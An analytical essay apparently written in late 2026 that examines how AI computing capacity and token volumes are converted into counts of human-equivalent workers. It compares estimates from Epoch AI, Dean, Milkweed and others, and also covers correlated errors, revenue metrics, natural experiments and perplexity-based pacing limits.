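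Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the method to an existing model, GPT-4. He estimated that the hardware OpenAI used to train it could generate 3 million tokens a second. He treated ten tokens a second as one copy, which gave 300,000 copies. The result depends heavily on that rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, and at that rate the same hardware would match 1.8 million people.

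In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the hardware used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of at least tens of millions of human-speed workers, though he adds that slow software and the physical world may limit the copies.

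*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines equivalence by results, treating AI and human research effort as equal when AI adds as much to research output as doubling the number of human researchers would. This is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but nobody can calculate it from chips alone because it requires observing how much the AI contributes.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

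The estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). The paper estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways. The first estimate, based on OpenAI's inference hardware, was 10 to 100 trillion. The second was based on ChatGPT's traffic, extrapolated to about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens, and the paper assumed that the API added another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion.

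They then needed to know how many tokens make up a person's working day. Their first answer used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute:

380 words × 480 minutes / 0.75 words per token = about 240,000 tokens a day

19 trillion / 240,000 = about 80 million workers

This treats each word a person thinks as worth the same as a word from GPT-5. Their second answer used METR's software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million:

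19 trillion / 8 million = about 2.4 million workers

19 trillion / 0.8 million = about 24 million workers

Denain and colleagues combined the two answers into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The thinking-speed answer evidently had little effect on the median, because the midpoint of the software range on a logarithmic scale is 7.6 million. Weighting the two answers equally on that scale would have produced about 25 million.

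Leaning towards the software tasks seems right, since they at least involve finished work. But they cover only a narrow range of work, and a token's value depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator handles 2,500 words a day, and a model would need about 6,700 tokens to read and write the same amount. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then equal 2.8 billion translators, more than a thousand times the lowest result for programmers. An amount of computation can therefore be converted into a number of workers only for a specified kind of work.

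### What makes the interval so wide

The interval's upper end is 750 times its lower end. The ranges that Denain and colleagues gave for their main inputs show where most of this spread comes from.

| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 0.8–1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Share of the chips' peak speed achieved | 5–30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100–600 billion | 6 |
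| Tokens in a human workday | 240,000–8 million | 33 |

If the errors are independent, the last row accounts for about two-thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The number of chips, the input analysts have worked hardest to measure, accounts for less than 2%. Measuring how many tokens models use on a wide range of real jobs would therefore narrow the interval much more than better chip data would.

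The ranges don't fully explain the lower end of 400,000 workers. Ten trillion tokens at 8 million per workday is 1.25 million workers, so the lower end must also allow for tasks that take even more tokens than METR's.

### Why counting brains gives a smaller workforce

Other analysts divide computing power by the brain's, and Epoch AI's economic model GATE uses a version of this in which the requirement varies by task. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day come to 1.16 × 10^20 a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the result is:

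1.16 × 10^20 / 10^15 = about 116,000 brains

Denain and colleagues wrote that this was around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but their figure of 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 58 million workers. The abstract of their post mentions "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

Even a factor of 60 exaggerates the disagreement, because brains run 24 hours a day in the brain calculation, while workers in the token calculation work eight. Running around the clock, 116,000 brains could do the work of about 350,000 people on eight-hour days, which is a twentieth of 7 million. The brain's computing power is also very uncertain. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second, the count rises to 3.5 million, half of Epoch AI's median.

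The remaining difference comes from what each method counts as thinking. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that a brain's 10^15 operations a second could run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A person thinking 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second. The brain method therefore gives each worker at least a hundred times the computing that a language model needs to produce words at the speed of human thought. Brains use much of their capacity for seeing, moving and thinking without words. An AI that reviews contracts doesn't need to see or move, but it may need some equivalent of wordless thought.

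### Other counts on the same scale

Chan and colleagues followed Denain and colleagues' method to ask how many researchers OpenAI's hardware could replace if AI reached expert level. They put the company's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. For a researcher's workday they used RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours:

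10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also treats eight hours of an agent's running time as a day of human research, although the two can be very different.

A more serious problem is that the 500,000 tokens are only the output. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes the RE-Bench paper as reporting that the agents also read about 29 million tokens in each eight-hour run. OpenAI's hardware has to process those too. Counting them in full would reduce the 20 million researchers to about 340,000. If the agents reused 80% of the input from a cache, and that reuse required no computation, the count would be 1.6 million, which is still below Chan and colleagues' range. The same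 doubt applies to Epoch AI's software estimate, since Epoch AI priced GPT-5's tokens on those tasks as output.

Milkweed is one of two bloggers who have estimated the number of human-equivalent workers for the whole world. In Milkweed's estimate, about $80 of model use at API prices did the same work as 13 hours of a software engineer's time. That is about $6 per hour of human work, which Milkweed estimated would pay for half an hour on an H100. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could then do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Since the world has about a billion knowledge workers, Milkweed concluded that AI could add about 1% to their number, even if it could do all their tasks. But a person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so hardware running continuously could do the work of 34 million people, or 3.4% of knowledge workers.

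01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as an agent that produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It estimates that the world had hardware for 6.8 million of them in early 2026:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200-equivalents running inference | 3.6 million |
| Tokens a second from eight chips, at 50% utilisation | 1,500 |
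| Agents for every eight chips | 15 |
| Agents worldwide | about 6.8 million |

01.me checks this against AI companies' revenue, which gives about 8 million, and against electricity supply, which gives 15.4 million. The three methods are not fully independent, since they all use the same figure of 100 tokens a second. Like Milkweed, 01.me counts how many agents could run at once. If companies kept the same chips equally busy at night, the chips could do the work of about 28 million people working 40-hour weeks.

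These worldwide figures cover far more hardware than Epoch AI's 7 million for OpenAI alone, so their closeness to it is a coincidence. A fairer comparison is the number of workers per inference chip, with every worker on an eight-hour day, which is about 15 for Epoch AI and about 6 for both Milkweed and 01.me. The three calculations have quite different starting points but agree to within a factor of three, much closer than Epoch AI's interval would suggest. All three rely on software tasks or coding agents, though, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other work.

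Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by each definition of a workday shows how much depends on it:

| What one eight-hour day consists of | Tokens | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| RE-Bench run, output only | 500,000 | 38 million |
| METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| 01.me's agent at 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
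| RE-Bench run, input and output | 29.5 million | 640,000 |
| A brain's computing power | about 55 million | 350,000 |

### A million copies at 50 times human speed

The best-known count of future AI workers comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about three years. Dean (2025) calculated in *Compute Forecast* that by the end of 2027 the leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. This would take only 6% of the company's computing power. Dean kept the share that low because a larger one would produce an abundance of research labour but leave too little computing power for experiments.

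Dean's detailed table has smaller numbers for the same quarter, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. That is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed by Dean's standard. The table therefore implies the work of 19 million people thinking around the clock, compared with 50 million in the summary. The summary's figures may be rounded up, but a forecaster comparing the scenario with actual events should use the table.

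The conversion also depends on the assumed speed of human thought. Dean's comparison implies that people think ten words a second, while Epoch AI used 380 words a minute, or just over six a second. By Epoch AI's standard, the copies in the summary would think almost 80 times as fast as a person. The million copies are a forecast for one company under very fast AI progress, and Dean calls the split of computing between research and other uses a best guess.

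### The count in late 2026

The 19 trillion tokens a day behind Epoch AI's estimate were probably too few even when it came out. Denain and colleagues had allowed about 4 trillion for OpenAI's API, but OpenAI (2025) announced in October that the API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. By April 2026 it was processing 22 trillion a day. Adding the estimate's 16 trillion for ChatGPT gives 38 trillion, and if ChatGPT had grown as fast as the API, the total would have been 63 trillion. Epoch AI's median works out to 2.7 million tokens a day per worker, so OpenAI was running the equivalent of 14 to 23 million workers that spring.

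This update assumes a workday still takes as many tokens as it did with GPT-5. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, which would raise the number of workers, but API totals probably include input tokens, which would lower it.

An estimate based on prices is much higher. Roodman estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 20-fold over the 14 months since October 2025. At that rate, the money that paid for 7 million workers at GPT-5's level would now pay for around 140 million. However, costs may have fallen more slowly for office work than for the benchmarks, and much of the spending has moved to better models that cost more to run.

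The two figures differ because a company can use an efficiency gain to run more copies of the old model or to run a better one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes more copies in its baseline. If inference efficiency grows tenfold a year, inference compute grows 2.5-fold, and companies use both to run more copies, the AI population grows 25-fold a year. 01.me expects companies to use every efficiency gain to run better models until 2028, so the number of workers grows only with the supply of chips, from 6.8 million in 2026 to 12.5 million in 2027. OpenAI's API token volume grew at an annualized rate of about 6.5-fold between October and April, which is between the two forecasts, though token growth also reflects longer prompts and more reasoning.

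Installed capacity could soon be much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Running day and night, the frontier agents would complete roughly 100 to 500 million eight-hour agent-workdays each day, which are not equivalent to human workdays.

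### Tasks that AI fails

All these counts apply only to tasks that AI can do. Denain and colleagues stated explicitly that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many things that AI cannot, however much computation it uses. For a job that includes both kinds of task, the count measures only how much of the feasible part AI could complete.

The formula also has no term for failure. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and software can identify the successes, each finished task takes twice as many tokens, and the estimate falls from 7 million workers to 3.5 million. If the successes can only be identified by a person, someone also has to spend time checking.

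Failures are worse when they fall on the same tasks every time. Ten payroll clerks who each get one case in ten wrong can check one another's work. Ten copies of a model that handles nine kinds of case perfectly but always gets maternity leave wrong are just as accurate on average, but none of them can handle maternity leave. GPT-5 resembles the copies in that it consistently succeeds at some of METR's tasks and consistently fails at others.

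The main reply to this objection is that AI can cost less than a human worker even if it often fails. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would earn $50 to $100 for the same work. Even at $10 an attempt and a 50% success rate, a correct result costs $20 on average, before checking. An employer can tolerate many failures at that price if checking is quick. So even if the count is too high as a measure of finished work, it may still be a reasonable guide to how much work employers would want to hand over.

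### Speed and numbers

A worker count does not distinguish between having more agents and having faster ones. Fifty agents at human speed and one agent at 50 times human speed both count as 50 workers. The difference hardly matters for answering 5,000 customer emails, but it matters for a mathematical argument that takes 100 hours at human speed and in which every step depends on the last. The fast agent finishes in two hours, while the 50 slower agents still need 100 hours because they cannot work ahead.

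Running more agents is sometimes more useful than running one faster. If an agent has to wait three days for a laboratory culture to grow, thinking faster saves almost no time, but 50 agents could look after 50 cultures. Agents also gain little speed when they operate programs designed for people. 01.me cites research in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to complete the same desktop tasks. It estimates that agents are 10 to 100 times as productive as people on code and documents, but no better than a person at clicking through menus.

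Hardware does not trade the two evenly either. Dean worked through an example with 1,000 inference chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, running a model of 10 trillion parameters:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip runs its own model for 440 users | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips share each model for 10 users | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

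Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies 440-fold and the total output about 15-fold. If analysts count workers by tokens, the same chips could therefore count as about 15 times as many "workers" when they run many slow copies as when they run fewer fast ones. An estimate is more useful if it gives the number of copies and their speed separately, as Dean did, because a forecaster can then judge which the work needs. In research, for example, extra copies may help much less than their number suggests.

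### Copies that share the same mistakes

A million copies of a model have the same education and habits, unlike a million employees. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their few best models, there are "basically 10 minds" making most decisions. Kokotajlo was worried about whose values those minds would have, but copies of a model also share its errors.

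Suppose that many copies estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then n copies are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and adding another million changes almost nothing. Human experts share mistakes too, but the errors of a panel of people with different training would usually be less correlated than those of copies of one model with the same prompt.

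Errors shared across copies affect some work much more than other work. When each copy handles a different customer's complaint, shared errors do not reduce the quantity of work, because a million copies still settle a million complaints. But the failures happen together, since a misreading of the refund policy would affect every customer whose case depended on it. The worker count is most misleading when one copy reviews another's work, because the reviewer is likely to miss the same errors the first copy missed. Companies can reduce this problem by using a different developer's model as the reviewer.

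Epoch AI points out that sharing could also help AI systems pick up missing skills much faster than people do, because millions of AI workers could learn from their jobs and pass the knowledge on to one another. One correction could fix the refund policy for every copy at once, which no employer can do with a million human staff.

### When the count is a lower bound

The objections so far mostly suggest that worker counts are too high, but the counts could also be too low. Epoch AI argues that the calculation will become more meaningful as AI takes over a wider range of tasks, and that it will then be at least a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do things that no person could. For example, if a model finds a proof that no group of mathematicians would have found, that work can't be converted into any number of human-equivalent workers.

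Chan and colleagues similarly note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, any count of equivalent average workers would understate how much a model adds to research when it goes from average to brilliant. The million copies in *AI 2027* are an extreme case, because they are superintelligent and could do far more than 50 million ordinary researchers.

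The lower-bound argument holds only if AI can do nearly all the tasks in the jobs that the count refers to, and there is enough useful work to keep the copies busy. Neither condition holds across the economy in late 2026. No model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and there is not enough demand for 2.8 billion more translators. In areas such as well-specified programming, where models finish most tasks and companies have long lists of software they want to build, the count may already be too low.

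## Whether quantity predicts what benchmarks do not

A count of tokens, chips or workers is useful to a forecaster only if it improves a forecast that already uses capability scores. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. What AI does to the world depends on how much of it is running as well as on how good it is.
2. The amount running can change while the best model stays the same, and the other way round.
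3. Analysts can measure the amount accurately enough.
4. Earlier figures for the amount improve predictions of later outcomes.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

### Many weak systems or one strong one

On some tasks, no number of weak systems can replace a strong one. A thousand people who know no Hungarian can't translate a Hungarian contract. People who hold the threshold view think the most important work, such as research, is mostly like this. If so, AI would contribute little to that work until one model became good enough, and would do almost all of it soon afterwards. A forecaster would need to know when that model will arrive and could ignore how many weaker ones are running.

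Whether numbers help depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 200 attempts do so 87% of the time. Extra attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero, or if nobody can tell the good answers from the bad ones.

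Lukas Finnveden argued in a 2023 essay, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, that AI will probably overtake human researchers through numbers first. Like Karnofsky's calculation, the argument starts from the hardware used for training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, three times as many as running the model does. Hardware that has just trained a model can therefore run it at this speed:

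tokens per second = 3 × training tokens / training time in seconds

Finnveden imagined the largest model that the world could train in a year on a quarter of its AI hardware at the time. The same hardware could then produce at least 23 million tokens a second, which corresponds to about 240 trillion tokens of training data by this formula.

Suppose that 100,000 people are doing AI research at any moment. The AI would produce 230 tokens per researcher per second, so its total contribution should overtake theirs once a token is worth more than 1/230 of a second of a researcher's thought. Its advantage at that point would come from reasoning for a long time, splitting problems among many copies, and producing many solutions and picking the best.

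Finnveden acknowledged that this argument works only if numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, which the threshold view denies. If they can't, people might dominate AI research until AI systems suddenly took over by a huge margin. The 2024 essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* makes a similar assumption about stronger models, suggesting that a million copies of the first human-level AI might together amount to a superintelligence as soon as training ended.

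The evidence so far fits a separate threshold for each task better than a single threshold for all tasks. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at some of METR's tasks and always failed at others. Running more copies would get more of the first group done but none of the second. AI becomes able to do different tasks at different times, so its total effect depends on both which tasks it can do and how often it does them. Research may still contain an essential step that AI learns late. Until it does, the number of copies would not predict the pace of research well, though it would still be a good predictor of how many customer complaints AI settles.

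### Computing that buys capability

Quantity and capability are hard to separate because the same model gives better answers when it uses more computing at run time, an effect called run-time scaling. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored about 20% on the AIME mathematics exam with little computing per question, and about 80% with roughly 100 times as much.

The computing needed for each further gain rises steeply, though. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling added about nine points. If the least computing o1 used on a question counts as one unit, the first doubling took one extra unit and the last took 50. OpenAI's later model o3 gained even less per doubling on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, partly because it started nearer the top. Using about 170 times as many tokens raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved its failures.

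Epoch AI and others roughly estimate that a company needs about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the gain from 100 times as much training compute. The company also pays for training only once, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question. A single task at o3's highest setting cost about $3,000. If the first human-level AI needs that much compute per task, its owner could run far fewer copies than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's calculation.

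Suppose a company has enough hardware for o1 to make a million attempts a day at AIME-level problems, using its lowest amount of compute per attempt. At a 20% success rate, it solves 200,000. If the company gives each attempt 100 times as much compute, the success rate rises to 80%, but o1 can make only 10,000 attempts and solves 8,000, which is 96% fewer. The extra compute per attempt is worthwhile only if wrong answers do a lot of harm, or if the problem is important enough that one solution is worth thousands of solutions to easier problems.

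OpenAI faced a problem of the second kind with Navier–Stokes, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they used about 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent working 2,000 hours a year about 440 years.

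The next month, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Another 4,000 problems of the same difficulty would probably produce a few hundred more results, so this is quantity in the ordinary sense. The 10,000 agents, by contrast, were all working toward one result. A benchmark that allows a normal amount of computing per question would predict the October results fairly well but the Navier–Stokes proof poorly.

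The contrast is less clear than it looks. A single prompt can start many hours of reasoning, so the October results may also have taken a lot of computing per problem. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents also doesn't show that 100 would have failed.

Forecasters can deal with most of the overlap by splitting inference into two factors:

inference compute = number of tasks × compute per task

If testers measure capability at a fixed amount of compute per task, run-time scaling no longer confounds the comparison. The scores then measure the model's capability, and the number of tasks and the extra compute used on each measure how much of the model is running.

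Quantity and capability have grown together over time, but quantity can vary between companies independently of capability. The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026) reports that Google capped Meta's use of Gemini in March 2026, which reduced how much AI Meta could run without making Gemini any worse. To test whether quantity predicts what benchmarks do not, a forecaster therefore has to compare companies or countries rather than look at world totals.

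### Many tokens and little revenue

Those comparisons require a measure that means roughly the same thing in different places. Tokens are a poor measure in this respect, as figures that 虎嗅网 collected show.

| Company | Tokens a day | Annualised revenue, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 180 trillion | about $4 billion, from its large-model business |
| OpenAI | 22 trillion, API only | over $40 billion, from the whole company |
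| Google | 32 trillion, API only | – |
| Anthropic | – | about $65 billion |

ByteDance processes more than three times as many tokens as the OpenAI and Google APIs combined, but its AI revenue is a tenth of OpenAI's. It earns about 6 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, so a fair comparison has to include ChatGPT's tokens. The estimate for the whole company last spring was 38 to 63 trillion tokens a day, which implies that OpenAI earns between $1.70 and $2.90 per million, or roughly 30 to 50 times as much as ByteDance.

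Different definitions probably explain part of this gap, since ByteDance may count video and free use of its own products. 虎嗅网 suggests the gap also arises because American companies sell fast responses at high prices while Chinese companies sell slower ones cheaply and in bulk. In Dean's hardware example, the same chips produced about 15 times as many tokens when they served many users slowly, so a company could report far more tokens without owning more chips.

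Tokens and revenue can also grow at different rates within one company. MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, while its annualised revenue rose from about $150 million in February to over $800 million in August, a little more than fivefold. Revenue per token fell by nearly three-quarters, although 虎嗅网 describes tokens and revenue as rising almost in step. The fall may be due to lower prices, more free use or a shift to agents that reread a lot of stored text.

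World totals have a similar problem. According to the AI Daily Brief's summary, Exponential View found that the world was using over 30 quadrillion tokens a month, 14 times as many as a year earlier. This is about 1 quadrillion a day, which agrees with the rough sum of Chinese and other use for June. Exponential View also found an average price of $2 per million tokens, down from $17 in mid-2024, and AI revenue running at $175 billion a year. But 30 quadrillion tokens a month at $2 per million would bring in $720 billion a year. At most a quarter of the tokens can be selling at that price, and probably fewer, since some AI revenue does not come from selling tokens.

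AI companies have better data, which outsiders can sometimes see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access to internal data, to monitor measures such as how it divides its compute, would help a regulator more than a public forecaster.

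For now, analysts can measure the number of chips and the growth in one company's token total well enough, but not the difference between two companies' totals.

### Revenue as a competing variable

If tokens are hard to interpret, a forecaster might do better to track revenue from AI customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies that spend more on AI are probably getting something more useful from it. Competition from open models keeps prices down, so Todd expects revenue to understate AI's value more often than it overstates it.

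Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini revenue, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different speeds. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

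Todd therefore proposed watching Anthropic's revenue growth once the company became larger than OpenAI and could no longer grow by taking market share. Anthropic had passed OpenAI by July. If its revenue keeps growing about tenfold a year, spending on AI as a whole is accelerating, and if its growth slows to OpenAI's rate, the old trend is continuing.

Revenue changes with prices as well as with use. According to The AI Daily Brief, Amazon will start paying Anthropic by the token in 2027, instead of by the hour of computing at close to a wholesale rate. This could raise Anthropic's revenue without any more AI running. By contrast, California negotiated half-price access to Claude for its state departments and local governments. If the discount leads them to double their use, Anthropic's revenue from them will not change.

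Revenue also leaves out free chatbots, open models that people run themselves and, most importantly, AI companies' use of their own models. If agents took over half of OpenAI's research, no customer would pay for that work. This gap is serious for forecasting the speed of AI research, where the compute and agent-hours that companies devote to research are better candidates. It matters less for forecasting how many support staff companies will hire, and revenue may well predict that better than tokens do.

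The price of computing is also worth tracking, because it can rise when customers want more AI than data centres can supply, and token totals cannot show that shortage. Todd reports that the cost of renting chips had been falling by around 30% a year but rose 30% in the four months to spring 2026. Prices soon became harder to interpret, because by the end of June H100s rented at short notice cost 40% less than at their May peak, while Amazon had raised its prices for reserved chips by 20%. SemiAnalysis argued that serious buyers were moving to long contracts and that demand had not fallen much.

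### A test of whether quantity helps

Whether any of these figures improves a forecast is a statistical question. A researcher could gather monthly data from a few hundred companies and estimate an equation like this one, in which i is a company and t is a month:

outcome(i, t + 6) = a × outcome(i, t) + b × log tokens(i, t) + c × log AI spending(i, t) + company effect(i) + month effect(t) + error

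The outcome could be the number of entry-level jobs advertised, the number of software changes completed or the hours that staff spend reviewing AI's work. Including the outcome's current value avoids attributing to tokens a trend that had already begun. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, such as a software firm always using more AI than a construction firm. Including AI spending shows whether tokens predict anything that spending does not.

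The month effect controls for capability without a capability score. All the companies can buy the same best model in a given month, so the month effect captures whatever that model does for all of them equally. For companies that use weaker models, the regression would need an extra term for their model's ECI. If b is clearly different from zero, companies that ran more AI had different outcomes six months later, even after accounting for the other terms.

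To test whether tokens are useful for forecasting, the researcher should also fit the equation to the earlier months with and without the token term, predict the later months with each version, and compare the errors, because a variable can have a statistically significant coefficient without improving predictions.

A similar test on world totals would probably fail, because only a handful of token totals exist for Google and for China, and because capability and the logarithm of quantity both rise steadily, which makes their effects hard to separate. If these two have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

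Noise in the capability scores would cause even more trouble. Suppose that capability alone determines an outcome and tokens have no effect, but the researcher measures capability with an error whose variance is a tenth of the variance in true capability. If true capability and tokens have a correlation of 0.95, and both are in standard units, a regression on a large sample would give measured capability a coefficient of 0.49 and tokens one of 0.48. Tokens would seem to matter almost as much as capability because they are a second measure of it, about as accurate as the scores.

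Real scores are noisy enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the pace of the past year or so, that interval spans about four months of progress. The trend also differs between measures. Progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes them harder to control for.

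The token, chip and agent-hour counts described so far came without a test of whether they predict anything that benchmarks do not, though a company with private data may have run one. In a related comparison, Exponential View found that companies in the top quarter by AI spending as a share of revenue had more than doubled their revenue in three years, while those that spent nothing on AI had grown by 15% to 20%. This doesn't establish that AI spending predicts growth, let alone causes it, though the AI Daily Brief treats it as the most concrete evidence yet that AI spending pays off. Young technology companies tend both to grow fast and to buy a lot of AI, and much of the three-year growth may have come before the spending.

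### Natural experiments in 2026

A natural experiment is an event that changes one variable for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Several events in 2026 changed how much AI people could use without changing how good it was, or the reverse.

Google's cap on Meta's use of Gemini could serve as a natural experiment. Google also limited other large customers because it was short of computing capacity, but the limits affected Meta most because it used so many tokens. A researcher with access to Meta's records could compare teams that depended on Gemini with teams that didn't. If the first group's finished work fell by 10% while the second group's rose by 2%, the cap would have reduced the first group's output by about 12 percentage points. Dividing this by the fall in tokens would give an estimate of the output lost per token. The period available for comparison is short because Meta released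 its own Muse Spark model in April and was also pressing its staff to use fewer tokens.

Meta later restricted how engineers in its Applied AI division used Claude Code and Codex. Its concern was distillation (training a model on the output of another company's model), not cost or quality. The restriction is unusually good for this purpose because it had little to do with how productive the engineers were. However, the division does specialised work on data for training models, so its experience might not generalise.

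California's discount should increase use among public offices that could already buy the same model at full price. Researchers could, for example, compare permit offices in California with those in other states before and after the deal. But the agreement also included free training and technical support, so if a permit office became faster, the cause might be the training rather than the number of tokens it used.

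The US government created the reverse case when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, as described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For almost three weeks its customers had a weaker best model, while Anthropic presumably had about as many chips as before. If customers' output fell sharply while they used as many tokens as before, capability would have mattered more than quantity. Some customers could have switched to OpenAI or Google, so a researcher would need to count all the AI each customer used.

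Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions in July allows a smaller but cleaner comparison. People who subscribed the day before the cut-off are probably similar to people who tried the day after, but only the first group got full access to Kimi K3. Moonshot could survey both groups a few months later.

All of these cases were brief or involved one company, so they could show whether quantity affects a programmer's or an office's output within weeks, but not what happens to a whole economy when the amount of AI running grows tenfold.

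### A perplexity limit and what a quantity measure would add

AI companies now also need a measure for deciding when to slow down. Current proposals for pacing AI development mostly measure capability. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on a series of limits, each of which a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed measuring the limits by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

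For a text of N tokens, with p as the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The sample was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions but doubts researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be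 an artefact of the measurement.

Perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

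| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, and reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of it.

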